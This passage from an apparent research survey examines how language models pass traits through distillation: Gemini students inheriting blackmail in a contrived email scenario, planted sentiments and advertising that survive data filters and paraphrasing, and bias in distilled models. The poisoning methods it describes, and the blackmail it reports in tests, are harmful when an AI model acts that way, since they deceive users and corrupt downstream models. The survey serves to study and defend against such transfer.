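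Pruned students lie between these cases, since they are smaller than the teacher but inherit some of its weights. One example is the earlier network with J = (1, 1), where the student is a copy of the teacher from before it acquired its trait, with the second weight pruned. If the teacher's step was D = (1, 0), imitation still pushes the student's remaining weight in the teacher's direction. If the step was D = (1, −2), the teacher's output falls by 1, and the student can match this only by lowering its first weight, which the teacher raised. Pruning therefore removes the guarantee that the student moves in the teacher's direction, even for a small first step, although it may leave much of the tendency.

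No published experiment seems to have tested subliminal learning in a language model pruned from its teacher. The closest evidence is from digit classifiers. Brockers and colleagues gave a student the same output layers as its teacher, but randomised all its hidden layers. The student still learned to recognise digits above chance by training on the teacher's extra outputs for random noise, provided there were enough of those outputs. The result held when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher. Students did poorly when their first hidden layer was much too narrow or much too wide. Randomising the output layer for digits reduced the student to guessing, and randomising the layer for the extra outputs nearly did. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, likewise conclude from digit experiments that a shared output layer gives the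 two networks a common set of coordinates.

If language models behave like the digit classifier, the pruning method will matter, because removing whole layers leaves the output layer intact, while reducing the network's width removes part of it. Mistral did both when it made its small Ministral models. But a language model is very different from a digit classifier with separate outputs for the trait and the training data, because it uses the same output layer for both. Meta's pruned Llama 3.2 models would be a more realistic test.

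## Traits passed through ordinary answers between different models

Developers usually distil a model by training it on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions about mathematics, code or everyday tasks, and seldom on lists of numbers. The student often starts from different weights than the teacher. When it does, number sequences transmit traits poorly, and ordinary answers transmit them better. In several experiments from 2026, dispositions passed between models with different starting weights, and deleting the training examples that visibly showed the disposition did little to prevent this.

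### Three traits of Gemini

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the sources of three unwanted traits in the Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model on example answers, and is called sequence distillation when another model wrote them. The team concentrated on this stage because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, after only pretraining and SFT, scored about the same on safety tests as the fully trained, released models. The team did not extend that finding to other model families.

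To measure negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another language model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, or doubt that the year is really 2026, they gave the model 800 prompts asking it to summarize documents from 2026 and counted how often it expressed that doubt. For blackmail, they adapted a highly contrived scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns of an affair and can use it as leverage.

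Gemini 3 Flash has all three traits after Google's own fine-tuning, while Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has none of them after its fine-tuning. The two models differ in their pretrained weights, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts. To separate these factors, the team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four different sets of answers to those same prompts. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Google has not disclosed the size of either Gemini model, but the team states that the two started from different weights.

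The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers inherited the date confusion and the blackmail, while the student trained on Olmo's data did not. The students of Kimi and GLM also scored close to their teachers. Since every run used the same prompts and student model, the differences between the students must come from the answers.

Negative emotion fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. The Gemini student still showed more negative emotion than an Olmo model trained on the same data, so part of this trait seems to come from pretraining.

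The team also mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data. For blackmail, a smaller share was enough, although those results were noisier.

### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

If a few examples taught the student a trait, deleting them should remove it. The team had a language model find the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. It then deleted these prompts or changed who answered them. Date confusion depended on the date prompts in the same way that blackmail depended on the roleplay prompts:

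| Answers to the date or roleplay prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | Absent |

Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting them had almost no effect.

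An invented example shows how this apparently contradictory result can occur. Suppose the student's tendency to doubt the date is a + b, where a reflects everything it has learned about answering questions and b reflects only what it has learned from date prompts. A logistic function turns this sum into a probability. Gemini's answers to the other prompts bring a to 2, and Olmo's bring it to −2. Training on the date prompts brings a + b to 3 with Gemini's answers and to −3 with Olmo's.

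When Gemini writes all the answers, the total is 3 and the student doubts the date 95% of the time. Deleting the date prompts leaves b at 0, but the total only falls to 2 and the rate to 88%. If Olmo answers the date prompts instead, b falls to −5 while a stays the same, so the total is −3 and the rate is 5%. If Gemini answers only the date prompts, b rises to 5 and the rate returns to 95%.

In this example, replacement works because it teaches the student something new, not because it removes the source of the trait. Its success shows that a few hundred answers can override what the student would otherwise learn from the other 9,000, but it doesn't show that the student learned to doubt the date only from the date prompts.

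The team tried other subsets, such as prompts that a model had refused to answer and prompts where an answer mentioned that the conversation might be a simulation. None affected date confusion more than their size would predict, but almost all affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when Gemini supplied only 89 answers, all to safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it is quick to play a role, and that the student picks up this readiness from many parts of the data.

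A model can only resort to blackmail if it notices the opportunity, and the fine-tuned Olmo model almost never noticed it. The absence of blackmail is therefore weak evidence about that model's disposition. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's data is a better control. It noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but when it did notice, it was the least likely to resort to blackmail.

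### Google DeepMind's explanations

Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filters fail. Changing only the answers removed date confusion and blackmail, so pretraining cannot have made these traits permanent, and the prompts alone cannot have caused them.

The team also doubts that subliminal learning is responsible, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. It adds that the scores do not look like direct copying, because students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. The difference in weights is the better argument, since subliminal learning does not require a student to match its teacher's rate. A student with different tendencies from pretraining could plausibly show one trait less often than its teacher and another more often.

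The simplest of the three remaining explanations is that the filter misses mild traces of the trait. The student may then generalise from these traces to stronger behaviour.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning leads the student to infer a persona, meaning the sort of assistant that would have written all these answers. The student would then adopt that persona's other traits, including some that no remaining example shows.

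The data may also fail to specify how the student should act in the tested situation. The student then falls back on behaviour it learned in pretraining, and deleting examples only leaves more unspecified.

### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the steering-vector study by Blank and colleagues, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. He sampled 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo fine-tuning mixture and trained each student with LoRA on the teacher's answers for one pass. The teacher and student always came from different model families, which mostly rules out transfer that depends on shared weights. His write-up is as informal as the original, but he released the code and the trained models.

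| | Negative emotion | Blackmail | Denial of facts sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained only | Nemotron 3 Super 120B, chat-trained | Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained only |
| Student before distillation | – | 4.7% | about 1% |
| After distillation and deletion | 0.68 out of 10 | 26.2% | about 35% |
| After another model answered the relevant prompts | – | 8.7% | about 5% |

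For negative emotion, a judge model scored the gloomiest passage in each reply from 0 to 10. Conmy deleted all 1,011 training examples that scored 1 or more, but the student still averaged 0.68, more than a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. He then ran the judge several times and deleted every example that any run had flagged. This removed 1,988 examples but lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Most of the student's gloomy replies scored 1 or 2, so it had picked up a much milder version of the teacher's trait.

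Conmy tested two other explanations for the gloom. One was that longer replies give a judge more chances to find something negative, but students of Gemma also scored higher for negativity per character. The other was that the student had learned it was Gemma and was imitating descriptions of Gemma's moods in its pretraining data. Deleting all answers that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as gloomy.

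#### Blackmail in large and small students

The teacher in the blackmail experiment, Gemma 4 31B, resorted to blackmail in nearly every attempt. The student, Nemotron, did so in 7 of 150 attempts (4.7%) before distillation and in 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterwards, with rates from 21% to 31% across three training runs. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26.2%. The rate fell to 8.7% when Qwen3.5-9B, which itself resorted to blackmail in only 3 of 150 attempts, answered those prompts instead of Gemma. With samples this small, the difference between 8.7% and Nemotron's original 4.7% could be chance.

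Nemotron is an unusual student because it is much larger than its teacher in total size, with 120B parameters, of which about 12B are active for any one token. Smaller students did not acquire the trait. A pretrained Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of attempts after learning from the same teacher, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in at most 1 of 30.

Weak capability explains the result for the 3B student. Nearly half of its responses to the scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting, and in an earlier version of the test it wrote emails on behalf of every character in the story. Weak capability explains the 9B result less well. Qwen used the email tool inconsistently, but so did Nemotron, and Qwen could follow the scenario well enough to respond to it. In one attempt, it read the emails about the affair and set them aside as a personal matter.

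The two students also differed in their training. Nemotron had already been through chat training and occasionally blackmailed before distillation, so the teacher's answers may have strengthened an existing tendency that Qwen lacked. Conmy did not test this. Either way, a small student's failure to blackmail is poor evidence that distillation has made it safe, because a more capable student of the same teacher might behave differently.

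#### Denial of facts sensitive in China

The censorship experiment is closest to ordinary practice, because the student was smaller than the teacher and came from another family. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts when asked about topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs. A filter found that only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics. The 3B Llama student, trained without those 4, still denied about 35% of the facts on 90 test questions.

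The untrained Llama model's 1% is an imperfect baseline because a model without chat training often fails to answer questions properly. Conmy made a better comparison possible by adding 660 prompts about China to the original data. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to these prompts, and about 5% when trained with answers from the more honest Gemma 3 27B. The original data contained almost nothing about China to replace. As in the invented example above, the new answers worked by teaching the student how to behave where the other data gave it little guidance.

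Conmy did not attempt to replicate the date confusion. He never saw it in 704 answers from eleven Google models, even from Gemini 3 Flash, so his short test was probably too weak to reveal it. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's update found it in two Gemma models, but not much more often than in a Qwen model of similar size.

### A planted sentiment that crosses model families

The traits of Gemini and Gemma arose unintentionally. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberately planted sentiment, a teacher model's fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered ordinary instructions, filters removed the answers that referred to the subject, and student models learned from the rest.

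The sentiment passed in nearly all combinations of two teachers (Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1) and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B). In a further test, Gemma 3 12B taught three more students. Asked in 50 different ways to name their favourite leader or religion, they named the planted subject in the following shares of answers, compared with 0% for students of an ordinary teacher:

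| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The Gemma 4 student, from the model family closest to the teacher's, acquired the least of the Reagan sentiment. Similarity to the teacher therefore does not predict transfer here, although it does with number sequences. The student's size may matter. When Gemma 3 students of 4B, 12B and 27B were trained on the same GPT-4.1 mini data about 30 public figures, the larger students acquired more of the sentiments. All three were the same kind of model, so this is some evidence that smaller students inherit less, at least of this kind of trait.

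Draganov and colleagues then applied stronger defences to the data. In one, they told a language model the planted subject and the method, and had it delete anything it flagged as suspicious. In another, they had a language model paraphrase every answer. The table shows the share of answers that named the planted subject, with Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. Deleting a random tenth of the data serves as the control.

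| Student | Subject | Random deletion | Informed filter | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

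With 50 questions, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so most of the differences between random deletion and the informed filter mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. Most students trained on paraphrased data still had a clear preference. Asking the student directly revealed the sentiment better than inspecting the data did.

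#### Did the filters miss hints?

Readers of an early version objected that the answers still hinted at the subject. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the pro-Stalin data was full of phrases about "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia raised a similar doubt about the British data, since a model may associate rain with London, or fish and chips with Britain. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models* proposed calling such transfer "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models.

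Draganov and colleagues replied that the overt examples do not seem to explain the transfer. The informed filter's results partly support them. In the British data, it deleted hints of this kind, including an answer that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party list that included bin liners, but the sentiment still passed. However, the filter flagged no more than 6% of any dataset, and the answers it left in could still contain hints.

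Another of the defences suggests how faint the remaining hints could be. Draganov and colleagues trained a 4B classifier to identify which of the four subjects, if any, an answer's teacher had favoured. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which makes it almost useless for judging a single answer. Over 1,000 answers, however, it would be right about 300 times instead of 200, a difference of roughly eight standard deviations. A student trained on tens of thousands of answers could therefore learn from evidence too weak to justify deleting any of them. Deleting every answer the classifier flagged reduced the Stalin sentiment in GPT-4.1 mini to zero, but left the other three between 34% and 56%.

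### Opposed teachers, the same correct answers

Hints of a subject are harder to imagine in a correct answer to a physics question than in an answer about parties or pets. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B towards opposite dispositions, one more willing and the other less willing to accept a risk of harm to people to reach its goal. Both versions and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that all three models could answer correctly, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

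They trained several students on these answers with LoRA, including Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. Neither shares weights with the teacher, and both are much smaller. The test, ManagerBench, gives a model a practical goal it can reach only by accepting a risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model tested | Harm-accepting version | Original version | Harm-avoiding version |
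|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student: Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Student: Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

This design has two advantages over the earlier experiments. The teachers differ only in the disposition, so style and general ability cannot easily explain the result, and the students move in both directions. But the effect was weaker with teachers made from a 24B Mistral model, and the Granite students hardly differed from one another.

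Tang and Yen also looked for which part of the text carries the disposition. About 2% of positions held divergence tokens, on which the two opposed teachers disagreed. These were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" or "hold". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not. Ignoring divergence tokens helped less here than in the number experiments.

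Rewriting by another model did not remove the disposition either. Three models each paraphrased the answers, three students trained on each version, and in all nine combinations the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more cautious. The disposition may have persisted because paraphrasing preserves more of the differences between the teachers than it seems to. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, about 64% of the words from the divergence positions still marked points where the teachers disagreed, compared with 6–12% of words from random positions.

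Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's worked better. With half of the answers replaced, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 47.4% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a student of the original model. The Granite student needed three quarters of the answers replaced. These shares are much larger than the 5–7% that was enough in Google DeepMind's experiments, but Google DeepMind had chosen prompts related to the trait, and Tang and Yen's science questions contained no obvious equivalent.

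On-policy distillation from the same 32B teachers also passed on the disposition. Students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 28.4% and 33.4% of the time, compared with 35.8% and 42.5% for students of the harm-avoiding teacher.

### How the explanations fare

Subliminal learning in its original form, which depends on shared starting weights, explains these results poorly. Traits passed from Gemma to Qwen, Nemotron and GPT-4.1, and from Qwen to Llama and Granite, even after other models paraphrased the text. The steering-vector account does not explain the results well either. Blank and colleagues found that an OLMo model's own vector for a trait did not help it predict a Qwen teacher's ordinary text about that trait. When Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector instead of a prompt to give a teacher a sentiment, the sentiment passed less well, even though the teacher's unfiltered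 answers expressed it openly.

Subliminal learning can still occur between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* finds that transfer between models is substantially weaker, but not absent. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, a Qwen teacher was instructed to identify as one of five AI models and wrote only numbers. A Gemma student trained on those numbers came to rank the assigned identity above the alternatives in all five cases, although two of them took 100,000 examples. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families, but more weakly. Google DeepMind's argument from different weights therefore makes subliminal learning unlikely to be the main cause, but it could still contribute.

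Mild traces of the trait in the training data could explain much of the evidence on planted sentiments. The filter found British turns of phrase, the classifier did slightly better than chance, and open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, transmitted the sentiment more strongly. The explanation is less convincing where the data hardly touches on the trait. Only 4 of Conmy's 20,000 examples concerned sensitive Chinese topics, and deleting almost twice as many gloomy examples made no clear difference. Traces can explain these cases only if they belong to something broader than the measured trait, such as a habit of deferring to official accounts or a readiness to play along. Conmy notes early signs that general political content may cause the denials, which would be a trace of this broader kind.

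The persona explanation fits broad habits more easily, since any answer can be evidence about the assistant that wrote it. It also fits the smooth rise in date confusion as Gemini's share of the data grew, which Google DeepMind considers mild evidence for the explanation. But a single persona cannot explain why Gemini's three traits responded differently to a change of teacher. It also cannot explain Tang and Yen's experiment, in which students became either more willing or less willing to accept harm to people, while their compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent change. If the students had inferred that they were generally reckless or generally careful assistants, both should have shifted. A narrower persona could still explain the pattern, but an account that allows a separate persona for each combination of traits predicts very little.

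Underspecified behaviour is the best explanation of why deletion fails and replacement succeeds. Deleting the date prompts leaves the student with no examples of how to treat dates, while a few hundred answers from another teacher supply them. Google DeepMind tentatively gives the same explanation for negative emotion, which depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. But it cannot fully explain the other traits, because a student that only fell back on its pretraining would behave the same way whichever teacher had answered the remaining prompts. Conmy's Qwen student expressed more negative emotion after learning from Gemma than from Llama, and Tang and Yen's students differed by more than 20 percentage points after training on the same questions.

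The most plausible account combines these explanations. The filtered data doesn't determine how the student behaves in every situation, and where it doesn't, broad, faint regularities in the teacher's other answers push the student towards the teacher's behaviour. It is unclear whether those regularities amount to a persona or to many separate habits. Language models did most of the filtering and scoring in these experiments, and they may miss hints that another model can learn from. A more direct test would train two students on the same filtered answers, with the only difference being whether they share the teacher's starting weights. If both acquired the trait equally, subliminal learning in its original form could not be the cause.

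## Social bias and planted bias in student models

A distilled model can be less fair than the large model it learned from, so testing only the large model for discrimination is not enough. The student can copy a bias from its teacher, such as associating engineers with men. It can amplify that bias, because a smaller network has less capacity for the details that would correct a stereotype. It can also acquire a bias that the teacher lacks, by imitating the teacher less accurately for groups that are rare in the training data.

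Telling these outcomes apart requires comparing the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, but many studies leave out this comparison. If that model is as biased as the student, the student's bias more likely comes from its size than from imitating the teacher.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a teacher and a student each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) belong to a minority. The table shows how many answers are correct.

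| | Majority (950 people) | Minority (50 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 855 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Student | 874 (92%) | 26 (52%) | 900 (90%) |

The average is the same, but the student does barely better than chance on the minority. A gain of 2 percentage points for the majority offsets a loss of 38 points for the minority because the majority has 19 times as much weight in the average. The training loss is also an average over examples, so training favors the same trade-off.

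Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found milder versions of this in older models. They distilled image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with classifiers of the same size trained only on the correct labels. When teacher and student were both 34-layer networks, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6. The student was as large as the teacher, so limited capacity cannot explain the loss. Lukasik and colleagues trace such losses to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong, since the student learns those errors too.

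They also distilled random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but fell by 5.9 for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women.

A class's rarity alone does not predict whether distillation will harm accuracy on it. In two image datasets where the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points when there were 10 classes but lowered it by 1.5 points when there were 100. The teacher's reliability seems to matter more. When Lukasik and colleagues gave the teacher less weight on classes it handled badly, the student's accuracy on the ten worst classes in the 100-class dataset rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. A model trained without a teacher scored 2.3%.

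### Temperature and group fairness

Distillation can also make a small model fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, studied the effect of the temperature used to flatten the teacher's probabilities. They used two measures of fairness:

- The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of positive predictions.
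- The equalized odds difference compares groups on two rates, the share of true positives that the model recognises and the share of negatives that it wrongly calls positive. It is the larger of the two gaps.

In one task, a 50-layer network taught an 18-layer one to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In another, the language model BERT taught its smaller version, DistilBERT, to recognise toxic posts in the HateXplain dataset. A third task used artificial images of coloured shapes, with colour standing in for a demographic group. The table gives the equalized odds difference in percentage points; T is the temperature.

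| Task and groups | Teacher | Small model without a teacher | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Toxic posts, by mention of gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by mention of race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
| Shapes, by colour | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.08 |

The students' overall accuracy changed by about a point or less between these temperatures. The demographic parity difference also fell as the temperature rose.

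The trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities carry little information. A teacher that gives "smiling" a probability of 0.98 at T = 1 gives it 0.60 at T = 10 and 0.52 at T = 40.

Higher temperatures may help mainly because they make the student copy the teacher more closely. On ImageNet, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted the classes on which the student's relative accuracy differed significantly from the teacher's. There were 314 such classes out of 1,000 at T = 2 and 86 at T = 10, when chance alone would produce about 50. The number of classes on which the student differed from the small model trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408. Since the teachers in the fairness tests were fairer than the small models, copying them more closely would reduce the gaps. It would not explain why one student ended up fairer than its teacher. If the teacher were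 more biased than the small model, a high temperature might increase the student's bias.

These results conflict less with those of Lukasik and colleagues than they seem to. People labelled "not young" made up 22% of the CelebA training images, so they were not a rare group. A gap between groups is also a different measure from accuracy on the worst classes.

### Gender bias in small language models

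Studies of early language models disagree about whether distillation increases gender bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) compared a teacher, the 12-layer GPT-2 with 124M parameters, with a six-layer student. Both completed 10,195 sentence openings about professions. For each group of professions, the researchers divided the number of texts about the less frequent gender by the number about the other, so a score of 1 means both appeared equally often. The teacher averaged 0.56, and two versions of the student averaged 0.51 and 0.49.

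This bias could be reduced without making the student larger. Gupta and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, and combined the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. A student of the same size then reached 0.90 and predicted text almost as well. However, the students that wrote fairer text were no fairer in their internal representations of words or in classifying biographies.

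Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, attribute the increase in bias to both the student's limited capacity and its imitation of the teacher. They trained versions of DistilBERT with different numbers of layers and tested them with SEAT, which measures whether a model's vectors for male names and pronouns are closer than those for female ones to its vectors for words about careers, mathematics or science. A score of 0 means no association. Students with fewer layers tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.82). Removing the loss term that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities lowered the average score from 0.99 to 0.67, but nearly three quarters of that drop came from one of the six SEAT tests, and scores on two others rose.

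Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, found almost the opposite for the released DistilBERT (66M parameters, compared with BERT's 110M). They also tested RoBERTa (123M) and its distilled version (82M).

| Gender bias | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (0 is unbiased) | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
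| CrowS-Pairs (50 is unbiased) | 57 | 51 | 60 | 53 |
| StereoSet (50 is unbiased) | 60 | 52 | 66 | 64 |
| StereoSet language score (higher is better) | 84 | 54 | 89 | 89 |

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. StereoSet also offers an unrelated answer, and DistilBERT chose it so often that its language score fell sharply. A model that picks between a stereotype and its opposite at random scores 50, the same as an unbiased model, so DistilBERT's apparent fairness on StereoSet may mostly reflect lost language ability. DistilRoBERTa kept its language ability and, on two of the three bias measures, most of its bias.

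*DiFair* (2023) supports this reading. The distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa did over 25% worse than the originals on its sentences where a particular gender is the right answer. A model can thus look less biased because it has become worse at identifying whom a sentence is about.

The SEAT results are harder to reconcile. On the same six tests, Ahn and colleagues' standard DistilBERT scored 0.99 and the released one scored 0.14. Neither model size nor the choice of test can explain the gap. The training run may have a large effect, since Ahn and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the original text, or the two studies may have computed the sentence vectors differently.

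The studies also reached different conclusions about how model size affects bias. Gonçalves and Strubell found that gender bias on StereoSet rose from 59.8 in a 70M Pythia model to 69.0 in a 6.9B one, although none of the Pythia models was a student. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement, because StereoSet's bias scores rose along with language ability.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) could not trace the bias to any one layer. Dropping particular layers when making a student model is therefore unlikely to remove it.

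#### Shortcuts

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) later tested capacity on more models. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, they distilled text and image classifiers of several sizes and measured how much the classifiers relied on shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. They used the spurious gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on data where the shortcut fails.

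Students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and the smallest students lost the most. Replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap for the smallest student from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues found that students close to their teachers in size did better.

Models of the same size trained without a teacher had smaller gaps than the students, mainly because distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data and left accuracy on the difficult data almost unchanged. By this measure, a student can look more biased than a model trained without a teacher even if it makes no more mistakes on the difficult cases.

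### Students of current models

According to *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), the 7B and 8B students of DeepSeek's 671B-parameter R1 show the same level of criminal bias as far smaller and less aligned models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models had a stereotyping rate of 10.5%, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. The difference in toxicity was much smaller, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%, and the distilled models were better at protecting private information.

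These comparisons do not establish that the students copied or amplified R1's stereotypes. DeepSeek made its 8B student from the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been through Meta's safety training, so the student may never have learned the restraint that an instruction-tuned model of the same size has.

Whether a student writes out its reasoning also affects its measured bias. BBQ, a common benchmark, contains questions about members of social groups, and the correct answer to its ambiguous questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), R1's 7B Qwen student answered 84% of these ambiguous questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. When it did not, its accuracy fell to 26% and its bias score rose from 6.6 to 13.1. Students can also be biased despite high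 accuracy. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports elevated bias in R1's 8B and 32B students, which answered at least 90% of BBQ questions correctly.

In speech recognition, distillation usually narrows the differences in error rate between groups of speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compared distilled versions of OpenAI's Whisper with their larger teachers in 27 combinations of model, numerical precision and dataset. The gaps narrowed in 21 combinations and widened in 4, but the overall error rate rose in all 27, in one case by 31%. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% for one accent and from 10% to 12% for another, the gap narrows even though both groups are worse off.

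### Bias that an attacker plants

Someone can also deliberately give a teacher a bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) trained students on harmless-looking text written by teachers with planted stereotypes. The students' BBQ bias scores rose by an average of 23 points for the stereotype that Muslims are dangerous, with individual results from 2 to 46, and by an average of 11 points for the stereotype that poor people are lazy.

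Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted advertising for an invented company, Gibble. They assumed the attacker could add only a few examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data. Unlike a backdoor, the advertising needed no trigger word. The teacher learned from 10,000 examples, of which 50 (0.5%) contained the advertising. The student then learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. The table shows how often each model advertised Gibble on the student's training tasks and on tasks that neither model had trained on.

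| Teacher and student | Student's tasks: teacher | Student's tasks: student | Unseen tasks: teacher | Unseen tasks: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 69.2% | 73.6% | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 63.2% | 74.2% | 1.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 69.4% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 70.8% | 79.4% | 4.4% | 44.8% |

Students advertised 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers on unseen tasks. The increase was much smaller on the student's own tasks, and in the first pair it was within the variation between runs. In the last two pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families, so the effect does not depend on shared starting weights.

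Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, since the 7B students amplified the advertising about as much as the 2B ones. Greater exposure to advertising is a simpler explanation. Advertising appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples, but in about 70% of the student's if the teacher advertised at its usual rate. Training on that data could easily lead a student to advertise in every answer.

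The set-up may also explain why 50 poisoned examples were enough to bias the teacher. They came from the student's tasks, and the rest of the teacher's fine-tuning data had no clean examples of those tasks to counteract them.

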